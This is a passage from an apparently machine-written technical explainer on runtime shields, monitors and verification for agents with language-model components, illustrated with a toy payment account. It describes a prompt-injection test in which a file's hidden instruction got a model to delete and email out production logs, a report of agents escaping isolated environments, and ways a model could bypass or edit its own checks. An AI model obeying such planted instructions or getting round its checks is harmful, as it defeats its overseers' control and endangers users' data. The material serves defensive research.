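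In the payment account, the states are the balances from 0 to 10 at the start of a round, plus a forbidden state for any round in which the balance drops below zero. The first pass removes 0 and 1, because a debit of 2 overdraws the account from either balance even if the harness pays nothing. It keeps every balance from 2 upwards, because the harness can refuse to pay, and the credit restores the balance after a debit. The second pass removes nothing, so the safe set is 2 to 10.

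| Balance at the start of the round | Payments the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None (the bank can already overdraw the account) |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 |

At a balance of b, the largest permitted payment is b − 2, up to the model's limit of 4. At a balance of 5, a check of the payment alone would allow 4, but the shield allows at most 3. A payment of 3 leaves 2, a debit then brings the balance to 0, and the credit returns it to 2.

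The order of the moves matters. If the harness received the debit amount before it paid, it could safely pay 4 from a balance of 5 whenever the bank took nothing, because the credit would bring the balance back to 3.

In this game only the first pass removes anything, but other games need many passes. Suppose that the account received 1 unit a round instead of 2. The first pass would again remove 0 and 1. The second would remove 2, since a debit of 2 and a credit of 1 would reduce it to 1. The third would remove 3, and after ten passes nothing would be left. The bank could overdraw this account within ten rounds even if the harness never paid anybody, so no shield for it exists.

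### Why the shield is safe and no stricter than necessary

If the account starts with at least 2 units and the harness pays 0 whenever the table does not permit the oracle's proposal, the balance never falls below zero, for any oracle and any sequence of debits. The proof is the earlier induction for the rule a ≤ b − 2, with step 4 of the algorithm replacing the arithmetic. If a round starts in the safe set, the harness makes a permitted payment whatever the oracle returns. By step 4, no move available to the bank can then overdraw the account or lead outside the safe set, so the next round also starts in the safe set. Because this version of the proof uses no specific amounts, it works for every finite game of this kind.

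No looser rule would work in this game, because if the harness paid more than b − 2, a debit of 2 would overdraw the account in the same round. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the general result, which they call minimal interference. For every action the shield forbids, there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which that action has a non-zero chance of leading to a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards.

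### The cost of the model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe in which states.

A shield's model can leave out much of the system's behaviour. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank and has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield's model omits energy use and records that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, that between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and that each valve setting must last three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres and the tank must stay below 100.

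In a driving simulation of 480 by 480 pixels, the shield took two seconds to compute and required only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded learner never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

Without such simplification, the number of states soon becomes unmanageable, because the time needed to solve the game is proportional to its states and transitions. An account with balances up to 10,000 and thirty invoices, each paid or unpaid, already has 10,001 × 2^30 states, or about 10^13. The balance rule does not depend on which invoices are unpaid, so we can drop the invoices and keep 10,001 states.

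A model can also be too simple. Suppose it records only whether the balance is "low" or "high", wherever the line between them is drawn. Because "low" includes 0, the shield can't guarantee safety from any low balance. A "high" balance might be exactly on the line, so a payment followed by a debit could end the round in the low band. The shield would therefore block every payment, which would be safe but would lead the owner to switch it off.

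If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, when the environment does something the model excludes, the game moves to what they call a paradise state, from which the system always wins by definition. This makes sense mathematically, since a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. In operation, however, after an unexpected debit of 3 units the shield would permit every payment from then on. A builder would do better to treat the debit as an alarm and stop payments.

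In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the user does not have to write the model or even look at it. This is possible because the simulation's code contains its rules, whereas the owner of the payment account would have to ask the bank what it may debit.

The shield must also observe the state. In the video game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would depend on instruments for these values.

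Late or missing information makes a shield more restrictive. Suppose the harness receives each balance one round late. It starts with 5 units and pays 3. The next balance is 2 if the bank debited the account and 4 if it did not, and the harness cannot determine which. It has to act as though the balance were 2 and pay nothing, although a payment of 2 would be safe if the balance were 4. Solving this version exactly requires a game whose states are sets of possible balances. With eleven balances, there are up to 2,047 such sets, and each additional balance roughly doubles that number.

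### Menus and corrections

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues call it, gives the agent a set of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both use the same safe set. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out formally, a post-posed shield needs only the addition of a rule for selecting the replacement.

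A menu works well for a learning program that can select only from the list it receives. A language model, however, may read the menu in its prompt and still propose something else. The harness therefore has to check every reply, and the menu only reduces how often the harness refuses one.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and picks one of its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only learner that found the best route ranked three actions and was not punished when the shield corrected it. An agent trained without punishment has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even punishment does not guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

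Bloem and colleagues illustrate why choosing the replacement is harder than it looks, using traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted a bug that made a controller switch green straight from the farm road to the highway in one rare situation. The shield turned both lights red for one step and then let the controller's output through again.

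After such a correction, the shield can no longer determine what the controller was meant to do, and a wrong guess could cause more corrections later. Bloem and colleagues' shield therefore tracks every state that a correct controller could have reached. It also limits each correction to k consecutive steps. If the controller makes another mistake during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

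For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a rule requires all payments to be in the same currency, either euros or dollars, and the model first proposes a payment in pounds. If the shield changes it to euros and the model then proposes only dollars, the shield has to correct every later payment because of that one mistake.

The time needed to track all those possibilities can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second. For a design that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, a set of rules with 12 states took 0.1 seconds and one with 18 states took 242 seconds. Three of the nine sets, including one with only 12 states but more output signals, had not finished after more than an hour. The researchers expect the critical rules of most systems to be simpler than this.

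*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) lets the engineer set a hard limit on how far a correction may go. Within that limit, the method tries to minimise the number of output signals that the shield changes over time. For payments, the smallest change may be the wrong one. If the model proposes paying 4 units at a balance of 5, the nearest permitted payment is 3, but a supplier who is owed 4 may not want 3. The owner would probably prefer refusing the payment and trying again next round, even though this changes the proposal more.

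### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering, handles unsafe choices differently. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a framework that can switch control from an advanced but unverified controller to a baseline controller that keeps the system safe. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, such as robots and aircraft.) Engineers normally have to prove beforehand that the baseline is safe.

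In the payment account, the baseline could refuse every proposal, which is safe from any balance of 2 or more. The harness must switch to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the account out of debt, so before accepting a payment it must check that this would still be possible afterwards, whatever the bank did. This check again gives the condition a ≤ b − 2, because refusing every proposal is the safest policy available here.

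The two designs differ when the baseline is worse. If the baseline paid a subscription of 1 unit every round, it would eventually overdraw the account from any starting balance, so the harness could never rely on it as a safe fallback. A shield would still find the safe payments, because the game covers every possible way to continue, while Simplex checks only what one controller would do.

Mehmood and colleagues' black-box version checks the baseline controller's safety during the run instead of requiring a proof beforehand. This allows controllers that work well but are hard to verify, such as neural networks. They prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, where neural networks prevent collisions even though they occasionally issue unsafe commands. A harness could do the same by asking a second language model for a fallback plan, testing the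 plan against the model of the bank, and keeping the last plan that passed. Neither language model would then need to be proved safe, but the harness would still depend on the model of the bank.

### Shields that accept some risk

An ordinary shield guards against every debit the bank could make. At a balance of 2 it permits no payment, even if the bank debits the account only once a year. In many environments almost every action carries a tiny risk, so such a shield would forbid nearly all of them. Probabilistic shields use a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each outcome of an action, and permit actions whose risk is low enough.

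The δ-shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available. Let risk(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after the action a, and let best be the lowest such risk over all actions. The shield permits a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ best

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If best is 0.02 and δ is 0.5, it permits risks of up to 0.04. An operator can change δ during the run because the shield stores the risks in a table. In the payment account, this flexibility doesn't help. Refusing carries no risk from any balance of 2 or more, so best is 0 and every δ above 0 gives the ordinary shield.

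Other shields set an absolute threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it permits the actions within a margin κ of the safest one.

A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the bank debits the account with probability 0.1 in each round and θ is also 0.1. At a balance of 3, the shield permits a payment of 2, which leaves 1. A debit would then overdraw the account, but its probability does not exceed θ. If there is no debit, the credit restores the balance to 3 and the model can propose the same payment again. The shield approves the payment in every round, but after ten rounds the chance that the account has gone into debt is 1 − 0.9^10, or about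 65%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its own shield as ignoring past risk.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a better formula cannot always keep risk within a set limit without interfering with acceptable agents. In a case like theirs, each morning's first invoice comes from supplier A or supplier B with equal probability, and paying either one is certain to overdraw the account. The owner tolerates a 50% risk of this, so an agent that pays only A is acceptable, and so is an agent that pays only B. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable agent must therefore permit payment of whichever invoice arrives. But then it also permits an agent that pays both suppliers, whose risk is 100%, because it observes only the invoice that arrived and not what the agent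 would have done with the other one.

A shield that tolerates some risk therefore has to give up something an ordinary shield can offer. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the agent's choices in situations that did not arise. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an ordinary shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, with a weaker guarantee. They build a third kind step by step from records of past choices. This shield commits to some acceptable behaviours at the expense of others, such as paying A but never B. It is safe and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, but it may need a very large number of records. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees a limit on total risk, for every policy within its shield that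 has no memory of earlier steps.

Shielding can also mean adjusting the probabilities of an agent's actions rather than rejecting unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a probabilistic shield uses noisy sensor readings to shift the agent's own probabilities for each action towards safer actions. A harness that receives only a finished reply from a language model can't do this because it has no such probabilities to adjust.

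### Shields for language-model agents

Several systems for language-model agents are called shields, but not all of them compute a safe set. *ShieldAgent* (2025) instead turns written safety policies into probabilistic rules and, for each action, uses tools to check which of the rules' conditions are true. An action guard like this may be useful without solving a game. But ShieldAgent has no model of what the environment could do next, so it would catch a payment of 4 units at a balance of 5 only if someone had already written the right rule.

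*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some guardrails meant to be deterministic still use a language model to write or apply their rules. A safety proof for such a guardrail would have to include that model in its trusted base or check its output.

Rules that aren't based on a model can also be overcautious. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded banking runs, their five general rules together caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also raised an alarm in 79.2% of the ordinary runs. The rules were strict because they flagged payments, which a banking agent makes routinely, whereas an ordinary shield is strict because the environment might do something harmful.

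In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) call rule-based monitors such as ShieldAgent largely reactive and try to predict safety violations earlier. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often one situation followed another in past runs. In one task, the stove came on in 31 of 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold.

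For household agents, a version of ProbGuard that prompted the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and agents still completed 80.4% of the tasks they completed without it. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but agents completed fewer tasks. In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of unsafe behaviour up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

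Like a shield, ProbGuard looks ahead, but it does not compute a safe set. Its frequencies describe what a particular agent usually does, while the game covers everything that could happen under the choices the shield permits. The old frequencies may no longer apply if the owner installs a new language model that behaves differently or an attacker makes the agent behave unusually.

### A shield computed from an agent's logs

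The closest match to the original method is in Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. Their shield limits the risk of irreversible harm within a task of fixed length, and the limit holds for every language model that acts through the shield. It works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent may write files" or "the user has confirmed". Each combination of answers is a state.
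2. For each state and type of tool call, they list the possible next states. The logs show how often each one followed.
3. The software puts a margin of error around these frequencies.
4. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the highest risk that any agent could cause with permitted calls.
5. If the risk from the starting state is above the limit, it forbids one more call in one state and returns to step 4.

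Step 4 uses the recursion

V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in the margin, of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

where V_k(s) is the risk with k steps left, q is a possible set of probabilities for the next state s′, and V is 1 in every harmful state. The first maximum covers whatever the language model may do, as "for every oracle" does in a proof. The second covers whatever the logs cannot rule out. With a limit of zero, the calculation becomes the game again, played for a fixed number of steps.

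The margin shrinks as the logs grow. For example, if there are 96 combinations of state and call, the overall confidence is 95%, and the logs record a call with two possible outcomes 4,000 times, the true probability of an outcome may differ from its frequency in the logs by about 3 percentage points. For a call that never appears in a given state, the margin includes every probability, so the shield treats any listed harm as certain and can block a dangerous call that nobody has tried. Step 5 can continue until the only option left is handing over to a human, which Baheri and Wei describe as "safe and useless", so the procedure always ends with a shield that meets the limit.

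One test of the method used a simulated file system with six types of call. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a well-behaved scripted agent and contained no harmful sequence. The shield was safe and forbade 4.2% of the 96 combinations. A simpler method, which took the logged frequencies as exact, forbade nothing and certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Forbidding every combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of all combinations.

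The researchers then put language models behind the same shield without recalculating it. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives percentages of runs for the scripted agent and four of the six language-model set-ups.

| Agent | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Successful, no shield | Successful, with shield |
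|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm. At temperature 0, the hidden instruction had worked on the 7B model in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield stopped it by blocking 39 deletions, and it blocked no other actions.

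The 3B model completed more tasks with the shield than without it. It tended to try changing file permissions before asking for confirmation. When the harness blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model asked for the confirmation it had skipped. A shield that ended the run at the first forbidden proposal would have been just as safe but would have lost those successes. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 started with the forbidden call every time and never finished a task.

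The researchers tested small models in a simulation they built themselves, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The certificate applies to a model of any size, but only if the list of possible outcomes is complete. That is much harder to ensure for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

The chosen facts must also contain everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and call are known. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test found a dependence in 4 of the 7 combinations it could examine. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it and can't prove that the facts are sufficient, because the test covers only combinations that appear in the logs and checks only for dependence on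 the previous state.

The shield is also stricter than it needs to be. In a test on a small grid with known probabilities and a risk limit of 10%, it forbade 50.5% of the available moves. It certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Part of the reason is that the method fixes in advance how many records of each call it will use and discards the rest. This keeps the statistics valid even though the logged agent's choices determined which calls appear often. If the method could have used every record, the shield would have forbidden only 25.5% of the moves.

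## What more can be proved by assuming something about the component

Baheri and Wei's shield kept every language model they tested from causing harm, but the smallest model never finished a task at temperature 0. A proof about every oracle must also hold for useless ones. In the payment account, one permitted oracle answers every prompt with unreadable text. The harness counts each reply as 0 and pays nothing, so it can't be proved for all oracles that the harness eventually pays every invoice. The harness could pay the invoices itself, but then the owner would not need the model for that job.

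To prove that the model's proposals get invoices paid, we need a contract on the model. The theorem then has the form

∀O. (O satisfies the contract → every run of the system with O reaches the goal)

The contract may be a logical condition on the answers, a limit on the probability of error in each call, or a statistical model learned from past runs. With either of the last two, the conclusion is also probabilistic.

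### A condition on every answer

Suppose that no invoice is for more than 4 units, and that in every round the model proposes to pay the oldest unpaid invoice if the balance allows it, and otherwise proposes 0. Even this contract isn't enough. If the account holds 2 units and the bank debits 2 in every round, the credit only replaces the debit and the harness can never pay anything. We also need a contract on the bank, for example that it skips its debit at least once in every five rounds. The proof is then short:

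1. The account starts with at least 2 units. While the harness pays nothing, a round with a debit does not lower the balance, and a round without one raises it by 2, up to the cap.
2. Ten rounds include at least two without a debit, so the balance is at least 6 by the start of the eleventh.
3. A payment of 4 from a balance of 6 satisfies a ≤ b − 2. The model proposes the invoice, and the harness pays it.

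The harness therefore pays each invoice within 11 rounds after it becomes the oldest. If the model breaks its contract, payment may take longer, but the balance still can't fall below zero, because the safety proof doesn't rely on that contract.

Someone still has to show that the model meets the condition. Proving this for a large language model on every possible prompt would take far too much computation, so engineers usually settle for a probability.

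### An error rate for each call

Suppose that the model misreads an invoice with probability ε in each call, and that a run makes n calls. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

Even without independence, the union bound guarantees that the probability of at least one error is at most n × ε. Adding the individual error probabilities counts a run with several errors more than once, so the sum is never less than the true probability.

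| Error rate per call | At least one error in 100 independent calls | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% |

In the last row, the union bound gives no information, since no probability exceeds 100%. A better formula would not help, because without independence an error may be certain. Suppose exactly one of the 100 invoices, in a random position, contains wording that the model always misreads. Each call then has an error rate of 1%, and every run contains an error.

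The 9.5% figure holds even without full independence, as long as each call errs with probability at most 0.1% whatever happened earlier in the run. The chance that all 100 calls are correct is then at least 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The example with the bad wording fails this condition, because after 99 correct readings the last one is certain to be wrong.

Testing can support such a contract. If the true error rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 2,995 independent tests would be below 5%. To support a limit of 0.01% equally well, the owner would need about 30,000 tests without an error. BEAVER can bound a model's error probability without sampling, but only for one prompt at a time.

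An error rate is an average over some population of inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random from that population. If one wording in 1,000 causes a misreading, an attacker who finds it can put it in every invoice. An update to the model also invalidates the contract, because the tests measured the old weights.

The inputs can also change without an attacker. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a neural network that helps steer planes along taxiways. It estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of images taken in bright light but in only 53.87% of those taken in the dark. A test set with equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of 72.56%, which is far from the accuracy in either condition.

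Watson and colleagues therefore measure the error rates separately for each condition and treat a journey as a sequence of scenarios, such as ten steps in bright light and then ten in the dark. The chance of an accident is the chance in the first scenario plus the chance in the next, starting from wherever the plane was when the first ended. They also give a rule that bounds the total when nobody knows the order of the conditions beforehand. An expert still has to list the conditions, and measurements in bright light and in the dark give no information about fog.

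### Replacing a vision network with its measured errors

TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system. It takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

A proof about this system would need an exact description of everything the camera might see. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the plane's true position and counted its answers. For the heading, the results were:

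| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Network's answer: left | Network's answer: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table, a similar one for the distance, and simple models of the controller and the plane's movement form a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. A program called PRISM can then calculate the probability that the plane breaks a rule within a given number of steps. The size of the tables depends on how many possible outputs the network has, so a much larger network would not make the analysis harder.

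We can work out the probability of a dangerous step by hand from the published figures. Suppose the plane is on the centre line but heading right. The network places it on the line with probability 0.842 and reads its heading as left with probability 0.107. The Markov chain treats these as independent, so both happen with probability 0.842 × 0.107, or about 0.09. When both happen, the controller steers further right, which the chain counts as turning too far.

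The researchers also added a guard that uses patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany bad estimates. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. Among the 82.1% of images that passed, the network read "right" as "left" in 4.8% of cases instead of 10.7%. In the Markov chain, each image fails independently with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because ten images taken moments apart in the same fog look similar.

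Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the distribution of images does not change. The later results for dark images show that this is a strong assumption. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but their software could do this for only four steps of the plane's movement within two hours.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the plane safe

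Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed the same plane without using any error rates. Their method works as follows:

1. Combine the controller with the plane's movement, let the network return any estimate at any time, and mark the states that break a rule.
2. Work backwards and mark every state from which the plane will break a rule whatever the network answers next.
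3. Keep exactly the sequences of estimates that never lead to a marked state.

The result is the weakest assumption on the network. A network satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe with that network. In an earlier proposal, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the same group recommended contracts on a network's inputs and outputs but left open how these contracts relate to the safety of the whole system.

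The weakest assumption does not require the network to be accurate. When the plane is to the right of the line and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, including one that wrongly places the plane on the line. All three make the controller steer left, which is all that safety requires at that point.

In the coarsest version, the controller and the plane's movement have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 303 possible estimates, the figures rise to 92,709 and 301, and the calculation takes about 82 seconds.

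Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption is infeasible, so the researchers used the assumption as a monitor that aborts the run when the estimates leave the permitted sequences. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it checks a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. Using PRISM, the researchers confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either rule in the model. They then used the measured error rates to calculate how often the monitor would abort. As the run gets longer, the probability of an abort approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

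If those error rates are wrong, the plane may stop more often than expected, but the safety result does not change. The payment harness has the same structure. If it paid every proposal without checking, the weakest assumption about the language model would be that it never proposes more than b − 2. The harness enforces this condition by refusing any larger payment.

### ProbGuard's model of an agent

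ProbGuard, a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour from an agent's past runs, relies on a Markov chain model of the whole agent. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as the stove being lit and the robot being outside the kitchen. When ProbGuard counts the moves between states, it adds 1 to the count of each move that is possible in principle, so that unseen moves do not get a probability of zero. It intervenes when the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, calculated from the chain, is below a threshold θ.

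Some rules have deadlines. For example, a car must start moving within 10 seconds of a green light. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so that a missed deadline becomes another unsafe state.

An intervention can stop the agent or prompt it to reconsider. For example, if the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, ProbGuard can add to the agent's prompt a warning with the rule at risk, the current state and the move that makes it risky. The agent may still ignore the warning.

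Wang and colleagues tested these options on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prompt to reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Prompting the agent to reconsider looks like the best compromise. It is a large improvement on the unmonitored agent, but one run in seven was still unsafe, so it is far from a safety guarantee.

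The driving tests used a simulator whose driving software contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before each of the seven violations. At θ = 0.3, the threshold that raised no false alarms, one warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each calculation. At θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%.

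Each Markov chain came from only 30 runs. The researchers calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. They say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. Even with enough runs, the estimate would assume that the next state depends only on the current one. The state does not record earlier warnings, but a robot that has ignored two may well be more likely to ignore a third.

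### Worst case or expected case

Researchers disagree about whether such estimates should count towards security. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) argues for assuming the worst case. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, with a list of the capabilities the skill may use, such as reading files or sending data. Metere wants to prove that no skill uses a capability outside its list. He analyses the scripts, but treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything, and uses a function to check each request and reject capabilities not on the list.

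Metere accepts that other methods could give results about a model's expected behaviour, but calls these "an additional reassurance, not a substitute". Those methods need an accurate probabilistic model of the language model, which the owners of closed models do not provide. Safety training does not change his view, because it makes dangerous outputs rarer without ruling them out.

His theorem needs a correction because his definition of containment counts even refused requests, so an adversarial model violates it by requesting a capability that isn't on the list. His argument supports the narrower claim that no capability outside the list takes effect, provided the script analysis never misses an effect. The default analysis in his consultancy's published software could miss one, because it searches scripts for known text patterns.

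The same system also illustrates the problem with relying on worst-case proofs alone. Once a skill has passed verification, the system stops asking a human to approve irreversible actions on the skill's list. If the list includes payments, the theorem doesn't rule out any payment, even one to a fraudster. Before giving up human approval, the owner needs to know how often the model would make such a payment, which a worst-case proof about capabilities can't establish.

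Watson and colleagues raise a related objection, that a contract on a vision network ensures safety if the network meets it but gives no measure of safety if the network does not. *Assumption Generation*, however, defends its pessimism by arguing that even very accurate networks can fail under attack or when conditions change. Păsăreanu and Mangal co-wrote both of these papers and the one that uses measured error rates, so the two approaches need not conflict.

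Worst-case analysis is the better basis for a guarantee against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the inputs, and an error rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't limit what happens on those. But a worst-case theorem applies equally to an excellent model and to one that returns noise, so it can't help an owner choose between them.

### Using both in one system

The payment account can have a separate theorem for each purpose:

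- **Safety:** for every oracle, the balance never falls below zero.
- **Performance:** suppose that the balance allows payment of the oldest invoice. Suppose also that in each round, whatever has happened before, the model proposes this payment with probability at least 0.9 and otherwise proposes nothing. Then the invoice is still unpaid after three rounds with probability at most 0.1^3, or 0.1%.

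The performance theorem holds because the balance never falls in a round when the harness pays nothing, so the invoice stays affordable. If an update to the model lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of a late payment rises to 12.5%. The owner will notice the late invoices and can go back to the old model, and the safety theorem holds throughout.

The harness must never use an estimate to permit an action that the worst-case check rejects, and the same rule applies to a language model's predictions. The harness may use estimates to choose among permitted actions, decide how often to prompt the model again, or decide when to call a human. ProbGuard could run inside a shield under these restrictions.

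Some requirements do not divide this way. "The harness pays the amount printed on the invoice" depends on the model's reading unless the harness can compare the amount with another record, such as the original order. Without such a record, if the model misreads 0.1% of invoices, the chance of at least one wrong payment in every 100 is about one in ten. The worst-case rules still limit the damage, since no single payment can exceed 4 units or overdraw the account.

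## Where the proof stops and the deployed system begins

The theorem that the payment account never falls below zero holds in a mathematical model where a payment of 3 units lowers the balance by 3 and does nothing else. It applies to a real bank account only under five further assumptions, each of which can fail while the proof remains valid.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the payment account |
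|---|---|
| Complete mediation: every action with an outside effect passes through the check | The model pays through a web browser that the harness does not control |
| Faithful translation: each real action does what the matching event does in the model | The harness sends one payment order and the bank carries it out twice |
| Correct specification: the rule says what the owner wants | The owner also cared who received the money |
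| Matching implementation: the running code makes the decisions that the proof describes | A programmer typed a ≤ b where the proof has a ≤ b − 2 |
| Protected checks: no component can alter the rule, the checking code or the log | The model edits the file that contains the rule |

### Actions that never reach the check

Metere says his framework makes only one structural assumption about the harness (the program that runs an agent), which is that it intercepts every tool call. He says every harness that uses the same file format for skills meets this assumption, but using a file format doesn't guarantee that a harness intercepts every call. Interception isn't enough either, because a permitted call may start a script that opens its own network connection, so Metere analyses the scripts separately.

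McCann's theorems depend on a similar condition, that a workflow step's code cannot act on the outside world by itself. Mashin's system runs on the BEAM, the virtual machine of Erlang and Elixir, where *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* identifies five classes of bypass. The paper's remedy is to compile each step to a restricted form of WebAssembly (a portable machine code) that has no instructions for outside effects. A signed certificate ties each compiled file to a classification of what it imports, and the runtime rejects any file without a certificate. This replaces a programming convention with a condition that software can check. The owner then has to trust the WebAssembly software and whoever holds the signing keys.

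Hardware can also bypass a check. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, so one of them could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 proof assumes that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. Anyone who adds one has to verify its driver for the proof to still hold.

The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in 2026, agents that laboratories were testing in supposedly isolated environments reached outside systems. Builders should therefore treat mediation as an assumption to check.

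One way to check for actions that bypass the harness is to compare effects with records. Metere's runtime requires the observable effects of a run to match, one for one, the actions its log lists as approved and carried out. The owner of the payment account could likewise compare the bank statement with the harness's log. A payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the harness, but this check finds it only after the money has gone.

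### Faults at the edges of verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code, disturbed the network and the file system during tests, and spent more than eight months searching for faults in the verified protocols. They found none there, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

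- 11 in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system
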